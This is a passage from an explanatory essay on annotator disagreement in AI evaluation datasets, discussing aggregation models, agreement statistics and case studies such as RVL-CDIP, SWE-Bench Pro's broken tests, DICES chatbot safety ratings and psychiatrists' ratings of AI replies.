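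where πₖ is how common label k is, zₘ is the label that annotator m gave, and θₘ(k, zₘ) is the probability that this annotator gives that label when k is true. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time call a reply harmful, while one who is right 95% of the time calls it harmless. If both labels are equally common, "harmful" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 and "harmless" gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The method therefore puts the probability of "harmless" at 89%, although the majority said "harmful".

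The original method has no measure of how difficult an item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label depends on both the annotator's ability and the item's easiness. GLAD can therefore attribute a mistake to a hard item instead of a poor annotator. However, *GPM* (2020) notes that the original method was generally more reliable in comparisons on several datasets.

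Both versions assume that annotators err independently. If most of them misread the guidelines in the same way, the method will treat their shared answer as the truth and estimate a high error rate for the person who read the guidelines correctly.

They also assume that every item has exactly one true label. Suppose the method has estimated that each annotator is right 70% of the time, and annotators split 60% to 40% over whether a reply is harmful. With ten annotators, the method gives "harmful" a probability of about 84%. With a hundred, the odds are more than 20 million to one, although opinion is just as divided. The method counts the forty dissenters' labels as mistakes, even if their view is reasonable and they would give the same answer next month.

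*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the method on DICES, which contains many people's ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations. As expected, the method reduced each conversation's ratings to a single answer and lost how the raters had split. According to the paper, the method is suitable when disagreement comes from annotator error. But the method cannot show that error is the cause, because it counts every rating that differs from its estimate of the true answer as an error.

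## When does low agreement show that the task has no single right answer?

If annotators still disagree after taking more care and seeing more evidence, the item may be indeterminate, meaning that two or more labels are defensible under the guidelines. Four signs suggest that a task contains many such items: careful, trained experts keep disagreeing, their disagreements are concentrated at a few boundaries between categories, each expert labels fairly consistently over time, and each can defend their choices from the guidelines.

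Each of these signs can also have another cause. Experts may keep disagreeing because a question is very hard, as many scientific claims were for the PhD students in DeepFact. Disagreements also cluster where two categories look alike, even if a laboratory test could tell them apart. An expert who labels consistently may be repeating the same mistake. People who have to defend a label can usually find some justification, so a defence counts only if it rests on the wording of the guidelines and other experts accept that the wording allows the label. Such a defence is the most important sign, because a hard question with one right answer can easily produce persistent, consistent disagreement at a single boundary.

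Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree, so their raw agreement should also be checked before looking for any of this. In *BenchBrowser*, kappa between annotators ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 across five groups of queries. The lowest value came from broad topics such as law, where the average rating was 0.96 on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant), with 0.5 for partial relevance. At least 92% of those ratings must have been "relevant", so a kappa of 0.10 means that two annotators matched on roughly 87–93% of the items. Kappa is low here because nearly all the ratings fall in one category, which is known as the prevalence problem, so the low value is not evidence that the question is ill-posed.

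### Procurement experts and reasons to buy

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied a task that shows several of the signs. Five experts in procurement, the buying of goods and services for organisations, labelled sentences from sales documents, most of them in French. The labels recorded the kind of reason each sentence gave for buying: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, or no reason.

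The experts had helped develop these categories, so their disagreements are unlikely to be due to inexperience. In early discussions, they had interpreted "We are deploying more police officers in the city" as a point about safety, residents' well-being or the tourism that a safer city attracts. They therefore adopted a rule to count only benefits stated explicitly in the sentence.

Even so, Fleiss' kappa for 389 different sentences was only about 0.28. On the sample's 111 repeats, the experts gave the same label as before between 71% and 90% of the time. These are raw rates, so they can't be compared directly with kappa. If the four categories were equally common, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that two experts matched on about 46% of the sentences. For them to match 71% of the time with the same kappa, chance agreement would have to be about 60%, with one category receiving roughly three quarters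 of all labels. That seems unlikely, because the researchers chose a mix of clear and doubtful sentences. The experts were therefore probably more consistent with themselves than with each other, although memory may have helped them on the repeats.

The annotators changed their minds mostly about sentences that fitted several categories. Items with no single right answer can therefore lower test-retest agreement as well as agreement between annotators, so consistency is harder to interpret than it seems.

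To find out where the categories overlap, Rair and colleagues had five language models answer nine yes/no questions about each of 4,699 sentences, three for each category of reason. A category counted as active if at least one model answered "yes" to at least one of its questions. Of the 1,951 sentences with an active category, 870 (44.6%) had two or more. This standard is lenient, but overlap remained common when a question needed "yes" from three of the five models, with two or more categories active in 36.4% of the sentences that had any.

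The experts disagreed most often on the same boundary where the models found the most overlap. The percentages below refer to sentences in the experts' sample with at least one active category.

| Pair of categories | Experts used both | Models found both |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and user experience | 37.5% | 83.8% |
| Performance and safety | 16.5% | 44.4% |
| User experience and safety | 14.9% | 50.7% |

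Rair and colleagues treat this match as confirmation that the problem lies in the categories and not in the models, but it is encouraging yet fairly weak evidence. With only three boundaries, the models and the experts would pick the same worst one by chance a third of the time, and they rank the other two differently. The models' percentages also imply that at least 90% of these sentences had two or more active categories, compared with 44.6% in the whole collection. The experts' sample therefore seems to have far more overlap than the collection does, and agreement on ordinary sales documents might be higher.

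It is less clear whether the experts could defend their labels. Rair and colleagues illustrate the problem with a seller's promise that automated data processing will free a team for strategic analysis. They offer an argument for each kind of reason: automation saves work, less manual labour makes staff happier, and fewer human errors help with compliance. But the sentence mentions neither happier staff nor compliance, so the experts' own rule seems to exclude both, leaving only the efficiency argument well supported under the guidelines. A better example is "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive", which explicitly states two benefits. The guidelines don't rank speed above ease of use, so an expert could defend either label.

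### A vague criterion or two categories that both apply

The nine questions also help separate two faults that look the same when experts give only a final category. A criterion may be unstable, meaning that annotators answer the question differently because its meaning is unclear. Or the categories may overlap, so that annotators can answer every question identically and still choose different final labels.

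The criterion for mandatory requirements was the least stable of the nine. At least one of the five models marked it as applying to 482 sentences, but the models split three to two on 38.2% of these, and all five marked it as applying to only 20.1%. Rair and colleagues point out that "mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or for practical reasons. Choosing one of these meanings might settle many of the disagreements. It would not settle the disagreement over the sentence about speed and ease of use, whose meaning is already clear. That sentence needs a rule about which benefit takes priority, or permission to choose both labels.

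The question about perceived quality was much more stable, with unanimous "yes" answers for 44.9% of the sentences to which any model applied it. But it may cause much of the overlap, because it covers any visible, tangible or positively perceived effect on the environment, on use or on the user's experience, and almost any improvement fits that description. Of the sentences that any model flagged for operational efficiency, 95% were also flagged for perceived quality by at least one model, while only 37% of the sentences flagged for quality were also flagged for efficiency. Rair and colleagues conclude that commercial persuasion inherently has several dimensions at this boundary. Some sentences clearly make two arguments, but a narrower question about quality might show that many others make only one.

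The team tried revising a criterion about reputation, on which the models were unanimous only 13.7% of the time. The criterion had combined verifiable recognition, such as certificates and awards, with a generally positive image. The experts moved verifiable recognition into a new question and merged positive image with perceived quality.

| Criterion | Sentences to which any model applied it | Three-to-two splits | Unanimous yes |
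|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation (old) | 826 | 34.0% | 13.7% |
| Perceived quality (old) | 1,130 | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Certificates and awards (new) | 84 | 28.6% | 16.7% |
| Positive perception (new) | 1,130 | 32.0% | 34.1% |

The question about certificates produced somewhat fewer near-even splits than the old reputation question, but it applied to very few sentences. The merged question was less stable than the old question about quality, so much of the instability had moved to the merged question. Rair and colleagues point out that changing a criterion changes a definition and creates new boundaries to disagree about. However, this was only one revision, and another wording might still work. The merged question was also broader than the quality question it partly replaced, so we would expect more disagreement.

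### Which judgment the experts disagree about

When a final label depends on an earlier judgment, annotators who differ only on that judgment may seem to disagree about everything. Researchers could investigate this with CUE-Bench, a benchmark of emotion in Chinese conversations and online comments. *Surfacing the Unsaid* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its three labels for each text. The first, stance, combines the feeling that the words express with the feeling that the context implies, each of which can be positive, neutral or negative. The second, intent, is what the speaker is doing, such as being polite, joking or resisting. The third is one of 25 emotions.

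Experts relabelled 300 texts that already had human-verified gold labels. The last column below covers only texts on which the stance labels were consistent.

| Label | Options | Krippendorff's alpha | Average kappa | Average kappa when stance is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 0.52 | 0.55 | – |
| Intent | 8 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Emotion | 25 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Zheng and colleagues list the average kappas under agreement between annotators, but the values equal the averages of two experts' kappas with the gold labels. For intent, for example, 0.79 is the mean of 0.87 and 0.70. The averages therefore measure how well the experts reproduced the gold labels, not how well they agreed with each other. But alpha for intent rose similarly, from 0.34 to 0.77.

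Zheng and colleagues conclude that stance helps locate ambiguity. If two people disagree about whether a remark is sincere or sarcastic, they will naturally disagree about the speaker's intent and feelings too. The instructions for labeling intent may then be fine, and rewriting them would waste time.

The rise in kappa probably exaggerates how much stance explains. Texts with a consistent stance are likely to be easier in other ways too. Kappa can also rise because stance narrows the choice of intents. Suppose there are two stances, each with two possible intents, and the texts are split evenly between the stances. Annotators who agree about the stance but choose at random between its two intents will match 50% of the time. Chance agreement across all four intents is 25%, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.33, even though the annotators agree no better than chance within either stance.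 Calculating kappa separately for each stance would remove this effect. Researchers could test whether the stance judgment causes the disagreement by telling all the experts which stance to assume and asking only for the intent.

The nine stances form 36 possible pairs, but four pairs accounted for 46.6% of the disagreements about stance. The largest, with 20.9%, concerned neutral wording that might imply either goodwill or hidden displeasure. For example, "Do it your way, then" could be a friendly concession or a complaint. These two readings attribute opposite feelings to the speaker, so the disagreement is more than a difference in strictness, unlike one between "relevant" and "partially relevant".

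The speaker presumably had one of those feelings, so the question may have a true answer that the text does not reveal. The labelling decision is still not well-posed, because the annotators have only the text, its context and the guidelines. A recording of the speaker's voice might settle it even if a more detailed definition of displeasure did not. The alphas also come from unusually difficult material, 300 texts drawn from a pool on which two language models had disagreed, so experts would probably agree more often on the rest of the benchmark.

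### Two readers with the same decision rules

Detailed instructions do not guarantee that annotators will agree. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) evaluated research questions about the atmospheres of distant planets. AI systems and simpler methods generated the questions from older papers. Readers used the abstracts of later papers to decide whether scientists had answered each question, partially addressed it, asked it without resolving it, or not addressed it at all.

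It is sometimes clear that scientists have answered a question. For example, one question was whether an unusually low estimate of water on the planet HD 209458 b was real or an artifact of the analysis. Three later studies found that the amount of water was consistent with that of the Sun, which answered the question and overturned the earlier finding. It is much less clear how to tell a question that has been "substantially" answered from one on which there has only been important progress.

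Two human readers labelled 90 questions independently, following an ordered decision procedure with worked examples. Their kappa was 0.17 both for the outcome and for a second label, which recorded what had happened to the question's underlying assumption. They gave the same label on only 41–44% of the items, compared with about 30% expected by chance. The margin of error for a kappa from 90 items is roughly ±0.15, so agreement was low even at the top of that range.

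Mao concludes that the categories are underdetermined, but the readers' expertise could plausibly explain the low agreement instead. One reader was a non-expert and the lead author of one of the systems under test, though the labels did not show which system had produced each question. The other was a commissioned team of professional annotators. The non-expert marked 9 questions as not addressed and the team marked 24, so they seem to have used different standards for what counts as addressing a question. The guidelines may have left that standard open, or the non-expert may have mistaken papers on the same topic for real progress on the question.

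Five language models labelled the same items, and their agreement with the human annotators partly supports both explanations. The non-expert's kappas with the models were between −0.03 and 0.10, while the professional team's were between 0.17 and 0.26. The non-expert was therefore the outlier, and using a specialist instead might have raised agreement. But the team's agreement with the models was also poor, so that change alone would probably not have produced good agreement.

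Two of the newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a much higher kappa of 0.60 with each other. Models from different companies might not be expected to agree this well if the guidelines left most answers open. The two models may have followed the guidelines better than the humans did. They may also have learned similar habits for filling gaps in instructions, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the guidelines determine an answer.

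Mao also tested the definitions more directly, using GPT-4.1. When the model labelled the questions again under the same conditions, it agreed with its earlier outcome labels with kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. When Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions word for word, kappa fell to 0.57. The model had apparently relied on what words like "answered" suggest as well as on their definitions. Human readers could easily do the same, and words can suggest different things to different people. However, arbitrary codes may also be harder for a model to use, so this test cannot show how much of the human disagreement came from the names.

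In a stronger version of the pilot, several specialists in planetary atmospheres would read the full papers, follow the same guidelines and label some questions twice. If each specialist was consistent but they still disagreed about what "substantially" requires, lack of expertise would no longer be a good explanation. The current pilot shows that these readers' labels are unreliable, but not why.

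### Asking whether any label fits

Researchers can avoid some of this investigation by letting annotators record that a label set doesn't fit. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from lawsuits against tobacco companies. AI systems sort the pages into 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and advertisement. The original release didn't define these categories, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria after studying 16,000 pages and revised them during the audit.

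Over about two years, seven undergraduates checked whether each page met the criteria for its assigned category, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure", along with a sample of the "yes" answers. The audit sorted the doubtful labels into four groups.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share | Approximate number of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Another category fits, and the assigned one does not | 3.84% | 15,400 |
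| Unknown | None of the 16 categories fits | 5.17% | 20,700 |
| Mixed | The assigned category fits, but so does at least one other | 1.49% | 6,000 |
| Unsure | The review did not settle the question | 0.98% | 3,900 |

Larson and Leach add the wrong, unknown and mixed labels together and report an error rate of about 10.5%. But only 37% of these pages have a better label available. For the other 63%, or roughly 26,600 pages, even a perfect annotator could not have chosen a single correct label from the list. Some pages, for example, contain only a notice that an image is not available online. The benchmark labels most of these as advertisements, but no other category would be correct either.

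An agreement statistic could miss this problem. If annotators had to choose one of the 16 categories and all chose "advertisement" for the placeholder pages, they would agree perfectly on a label that doesn't fit. They might also agree by habit on a page that fits two categories. For instance, the benchmark almost always labels a handwritten letter "handwritten" rather than "letter". Larson and Leach made this custom an explicit rule, so such a page now has one answer.

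Mistakes are harder to tell apart from missing rules than the table suggests. Larson and Leach write in their criteria that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, yet they relabelled 3,878 letters, 3,253 of them as memos. Only 1.72% of memos had a wrong label of any kind, so few corrections went the other way. Random slips would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern. The original labellers may have used a broader definition of "letter", in which case many of these labels are wrong only under criteria written later.

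Bank checks are an even clearer example. They appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because they were more common there, making up 8.8% of the pages reviewed compared with 3.8% for "invoice". If the 3.8% rate holds for all 25,000 invoices, about 950 of them are checks, which could account for around half of the 1,846 invoices that the audit moved to "budget". Assigning checks to "budget" is reasonable, but an annotator who labelled a check as an invoice before that rule existed did not break any guideline.

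The reviewers agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 on 1,500 pages from five categories. These categories included letters and memos but not budgets, invoices or forms, which also had high error rates, so agreement on those could be worse. The reviewers also saw each assigned label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

### When hidden tests set the gold answer

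The same question arises when a program checks the answers. In SWE-Bench Pro, an AI system reads a description of a change to some software and writes the code, which is then checked by hidden tests that serve as the gold label. The task is well-posed only if a competent programmer can work out from the description and the existing code what the tests will require.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of a coding benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) being judged broken. In the other, experienced software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

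Most of the faults fell into four groups. Some tests demanded details that the description never mentioned, such as one particular way of building a feature. Some descriptions left out whole requirements that a programmer could not reasonably infer, and others pointed to the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass, which is a fault in the grading rather than a sign of an unclear task. Weak grading was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents' review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting these shares leaves at most about 23% and 25%, or roughly 170 to 180 tasks, that were broken mainly because the description did not match what the tests demanded.

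An audit of the older SWE-bench Verified found similar faults. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that 59.4% of 138 audited tasks were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required specific function names that were not in the description, so working code could fail because the programmer chose another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked unrelated features. These rates do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that one of its models had repeatedly failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the company withdrew that recommendation after the later audit.

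The reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro agreed more about whether tasks were broken than about why. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. Their views of what was wrong overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the categories the agents identified. That figure is hard to compare with a kappa, especially since the engineers often chose several categories for one task, which makes an overlap more likely. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because two reviewers can find the same mismatch and categorize it differently. If a test requires a function name that the description omits, one reviewer may call the test too strict and another may call the description incomplete.

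The engineers formed their first judgments before seeing the automatic analysis, which makes their verdicts more independent. However, they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have expected to find faults. Mixing in a random sample of the other 445 tasks, without telling the engineers which tasks were flagged, would have shown how often they call an unflagged task broken and revealed some of the faults that the filter missed.

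## How can reasonable differences of judgment be told from a badly defined task?

Few people care whether a bank check counts as "budget" or "invoice", so a team can settle it with a rule. A rule about which jokes are offensive is harder to impose, because many people who understand the question will still reject the rule. When annotators disagree about whether a joke is offensive, their labels may accurately record how people differ, or the question may have been vague.

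### Defect or information?

Researchers have traditionally treated low agreement as a defect to remove before using the labels. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) oppose this view in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* and describe two versions of it. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl want to find and remove biases and artifacts in the data, while Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman would score systems only on items that annotators largely agree about.

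The traditional view has good reasons behind it. A benchmark that counts matches with gold labels can't score a system fairly on an item where half the experts would have chosen the other label. Much disagreement also comes from plain error. Nahum and colleagues' annotators, for example, missed some contradictions until they discussed the items.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, which a single label hides. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Basile and colleagues add that dropping contested items may raise scores but hides what the task is really like. This position is called perspectivism. According to *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), its weak form considers several perspectives only during annotation,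 while in its strong form the system's output should also represent them.

The two sides are closer than they seem, and differ mostly over what to do when nobody knows why annotators disagreed. Plank counts attention slips as errors and says that separating them from real variation is an open challenge. Basile and colleagues trace disagreement to the annotator, the item and the context, but they assume that the task is "properly defined", so their argument does not defend vague questions.

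### Whose offence counts?

Suppose 100 people read a chatbot's joke about elderly drivers and answer the question "Does this reply offend you?" Thirty say yes and seventy say no. The question is well-posed for each person, since the joke either offends them or it doesn't. Alpha across many such jokes could be close to zero even if every label were correct. Asking the same people again would be a better check on the data. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) makes a similar point about favourite ice cream flavours, which can differ from person to person, though each person should give the same answer when asked again.

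Now suppose a benchmark asks "Is this reply offensive?" and stores one gold label. Annotators have to decide whose offence counts, and several answers are reasonable:

- If the standard is what most adults feel, the joke is not offensive.
- If the standard is what most people over 70 feel, it may well be.
- If the standard is a company policy against jokes about age, it is offensive whatever anyone feels.

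Any of these standpoints would determine the gold label, but the first two require a survey because an annotator could only guess what other people feel. If the guidelines don't state a standpoint, annotators will choose different ones, and the gold label will depend on who was recruited.

Chew and colleagues express the difference between the two questions as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μᵢⱼ is the label that annotator i believes is right for item j, μⱼ is the shared interpretation and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable departure from it. "Does this offend you?" asks for μᵢⱼ. A single gold label makes sense only if δᵢⱼ is negligible or the guidelines tell annotators to set it aside.

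δᵢⱼ does not include mistakes an annotator makes by their own standard. In one of Chew and colleagues' examples, two people both believe sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly misses it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss."

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a team should choose between descriptive and prescriptive annotation before collecting labels, because otherwise the labels will be unsuitable for either purpose. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

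They tested the idea on 200 Twitter posts, which three groups of 20 people labelled as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

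Alpha would be almost identical to kappa here, because each group supplied 4,000 labels. Label imbalance does not explain the differences either. The rarer label's share, calculated from the table, was about 20% in the groups with low agreement and 17% in the group with detailed guidelines.

The kappa of 0.20 is a finding about how much people differed when they gave their own opinions. The other group was supposed to apply a common standard, so its kappa of 0.15 is a failure. Its members disagreed on much the same posts as the first group, so they had probably fallen back on their own views. A prescriptive question with a short definition can therefore produce labels that seem to apply a policy but actually record the annotators' opinions.

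Röttger and colleagues concede that low agreement in a descriptive project can still come from annotator error, and that the agreement statistic cannot show whether it does. Descriptive labels also have to represent some group of people, which can take dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, far more than most datasets have. One study they cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

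### What a tighter definition can reveal

If disagreement vanishes when a team tightens its definition, the old definition was too loose for a prescriptive task. But the annotators weren't necessarily confused. Annotators following detailed guidelines have to set their own views aside, so even people with very different values can agree on labels.

To distinguish the two cases, a team could ask the same people for both their personal opinions and their labels, before and after introducing the new rule. If their opinions converge along with their labels, they had probably understood the words differently. If they apply the new rule consistently but still hold different opinions, the rule has overridden a real difference of judgment. Röttger and colleagues come close to this design, but each of their annotators answered only one question, so some of the disagreement in the opinion group may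 have been about what "hateful" means.

Disagreement that remains after the guidelines are revised is also hard to interpret. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that tested its guidelines on about 50 samples and revised them before five people labelled each item. The five labels were all different on only about 1% of items. The paper takes this as evidence that the remaining disagreement came from boundary cases rather than unclear guidelines, which would have caused more random divergence.

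This evidence is weak because five annotators rarely give five different labels, even when they choose at random. With five equally likely labels, they would do so on 5!/5⁵, or 3.8%, of items. Unclear guidelines more often leave annotators choosing between two labels, in which case they could never give five different answers. How often they split three to two would be more informative.

### Disagreement that follows the annotator

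Differences of judgment should be fairly stable over time, which can be checked with a dataset called VariErr. Four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another in 500 pairs and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged whether everyone's labels and explanations were valid, including their own, without knowing whose they were. In Chew and colleagues' models of these data, a typical annotator departed from the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels. Annotators therefore seem to have stood by many of their departures from the consensus. However, the rejection rate varied widely between annotators, and four people are too few to say what is typical.

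A label that changes on a second reading was not necessarily careless. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The changes had a pattern, with similar functions appearing in both readings but starting one step apart. This was only one reader, but it suggests that an interpretation can shift over time without becoming random.

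If differences between annotators are stable, they should also be predictable. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in learning from disagreement, in which systems had to predict either the spread of labels for each item or the label a particular annotator would give. The winning system predicted individual annotators much better with examples of their earlier labels, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team's system did benefit from information about nationality and ethnicity.

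Annotators were more predictable on some tasks than on others. For irony, the best system mispredicted 28.9% of individual labels, only slightly better than the 31.6% error from always guessing the most common label. For whether two questions mean the same thing, the average error fell from 36% of the scale to 8%. That comparison may overstate how predictable the annotators were, because the systems could also use their written explanations, which can reveal the label.

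But a vague definition can also make annotators predictable. One pair in the competition was "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four annotators rated how close the questions are in meaning as −1, −3, 5 and 4 on a scale from −5 to 5. If the guidelines don't specify how loose a paraphrase may be, each annotator will settle on a personal standard and apply it to every item. Stable, predictable ratings are therefore evidence against random slips, but we can't tell from them whether the annotators have different values or the guidelines have a gap.

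Stronger evidence comes from comparing people's labels with values or experiences that researchers measured separately. If the labels follow these, a personal habit of labelling is a less likely explanation for the differences. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27%.

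Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests. Some of the traits' effect may also come from how people use a 100-point scale. Scale use is a weaker explanation for their finding that traits change the weight people give to particular harms, such as harm to children, although those effects were small.

Disagreement between raters may reflect real differences of judgment even when it is only weakly linked to demographics, since two people of the same age and background can easily disagree about a joke. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which moral values and raters' individual behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographic groups did. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also found demographics less influential and cites other research in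 which task-related attitudes mattered more.

### Chatbot safety in DICES

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) created an early resource for studying such differences in AI safety. They recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups. Everyone rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Two raters could therefore both rate a conversation unsafe, but for different reasons.

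Safety experts also gave each conversation a gold label, which differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Random slips by individual raters probably don't explain this, since they would rarely change the majority among about a hundred people. The experts' job included writing rater guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter policy than the crowd did. In that case, the 34% reflects a difference between two standards and is not an error rate for either group.

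Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They acknowledged that more work was needed to distinguish sincere differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, took up that problem. They fitted a simple model to each rater's labels, made up of rules such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". They then looked for rules that appeared in a rater's model but not in a model of the experts' labels. This revealed three patterns:

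- Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had said, although they were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting or refusing the user.
- Some objected when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a failure to follow the task and the other two as ambiguities in the policy. The first may be partly an ambiguity too. The form highlighted the chatbot's last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues describe its questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content. If the raters saw similar wording, they could reasonably have thought they were meant to judge the whole conversation.

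The analysis also compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot later responded kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials rated this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues treat this contrast as a difference in values, but the chatbot was changing the subject, which they elsewhere treat as an ambiguity in the policy.

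A disagreement can reflect both reasonable differences of judgment and a badly defined task. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is blurry, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. A rule about changing the subject would make the decision well defined, but it would also favor one group's judgment over the other's. The evidence for group differences is tentative, partly because the analysis seems to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed.

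### Psychiatrists who used the same rubric

Trained experts can also differ in their values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric, with eight factors on five-point scales, to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a coefficient that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings have little in common. Agreement was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm.

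In interviews, one of the psychiatrists described putting safety first, another wanting above all to keep the person engaged, and the third emphasising cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging the scores produces "arithmetic compromises" that perhaps none of the three believes in.

The interviews make this plausible, but some of the disagreement could simply come from differences in strictness, since some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points. Such differences can also produce a negative alpha, like the −0.203 that Jafari and colleagues report for one factor. If one rater gave every reply a 3, another a 4 and a third a 5, alpha would be about −0.5, even though they never disagreed about which reply was better. Clearer examples of what each score means might reduce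 these differences. Comparing how the psychiatrists ranked the replies would better test whether their philosophies conflict.

Oesterling and colleagues point out that people's explanations of their own judgments can also be unreliable. A more direct test would be to have each psychiatrist rate some replies as a colleague with a different approach would. If they could reproduce each other's scores, that would show that they understood both the replies and the rubric, and that their remaining differences were about priorities.

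### Does a majority vote make a label valid?

Goldfarb and colleagues, whose labels for AI news reporting were discussed at the start, revise ambiguous standards but put deeper differences, or "reasonable pluralism", to a larger panel and, if necessary, a vote. The distinction is sensible, but they give no test for it. Disagreement that survives several revisions might be pluralism, or the wording might still be unclear. The experts' written reasons for their ratings could help. A rule needs revising if two experts interpret it differently, but the disagreement is pluralism if they agree on what the rule means and weigh the considerations differently.

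Goldfarb and colleagues settled some of these differences in their definitions. For example, a chatbot counts as neutral if it argues for one side because the user asked it to. An expert who dislikes that rule can still apply it. Two experts reached an alpha of 0.72 on neutrality, which shows that they could apply the definition fairly consistently. It doesn't show that the definition is the best one, and the team doesn't claim that it is. On the direction of political lean, alpha was 0.65, just below the team's minimum of 0.67. The team doesn't say how many items went to the larger group, so it is unclear how many gold labels depend on a vote.

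When a question has a right answer and experts err independently, voting can help find it. But when experts can reasonably disagree, there is no right answer, and the result depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 55% of all qualified experts would call an article neutral. A random panel of nine would reach that verdict by majority vote 62% of the time, so two such panels would agree only 53% of the time. Two panels of 99 would agree about 73% of the time. A larger panel makes the label more reproducible, but 45% of experts would still reasonably object to it.

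Whether the label is valid therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A vote is the right way to record what most experts in a field think, provided the panel is large and represents the field. But if the benchmark is meant to measure neutrality itself, the vote adds no evidence that the majority's conception of neutrality is right. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another panel might choose differently.

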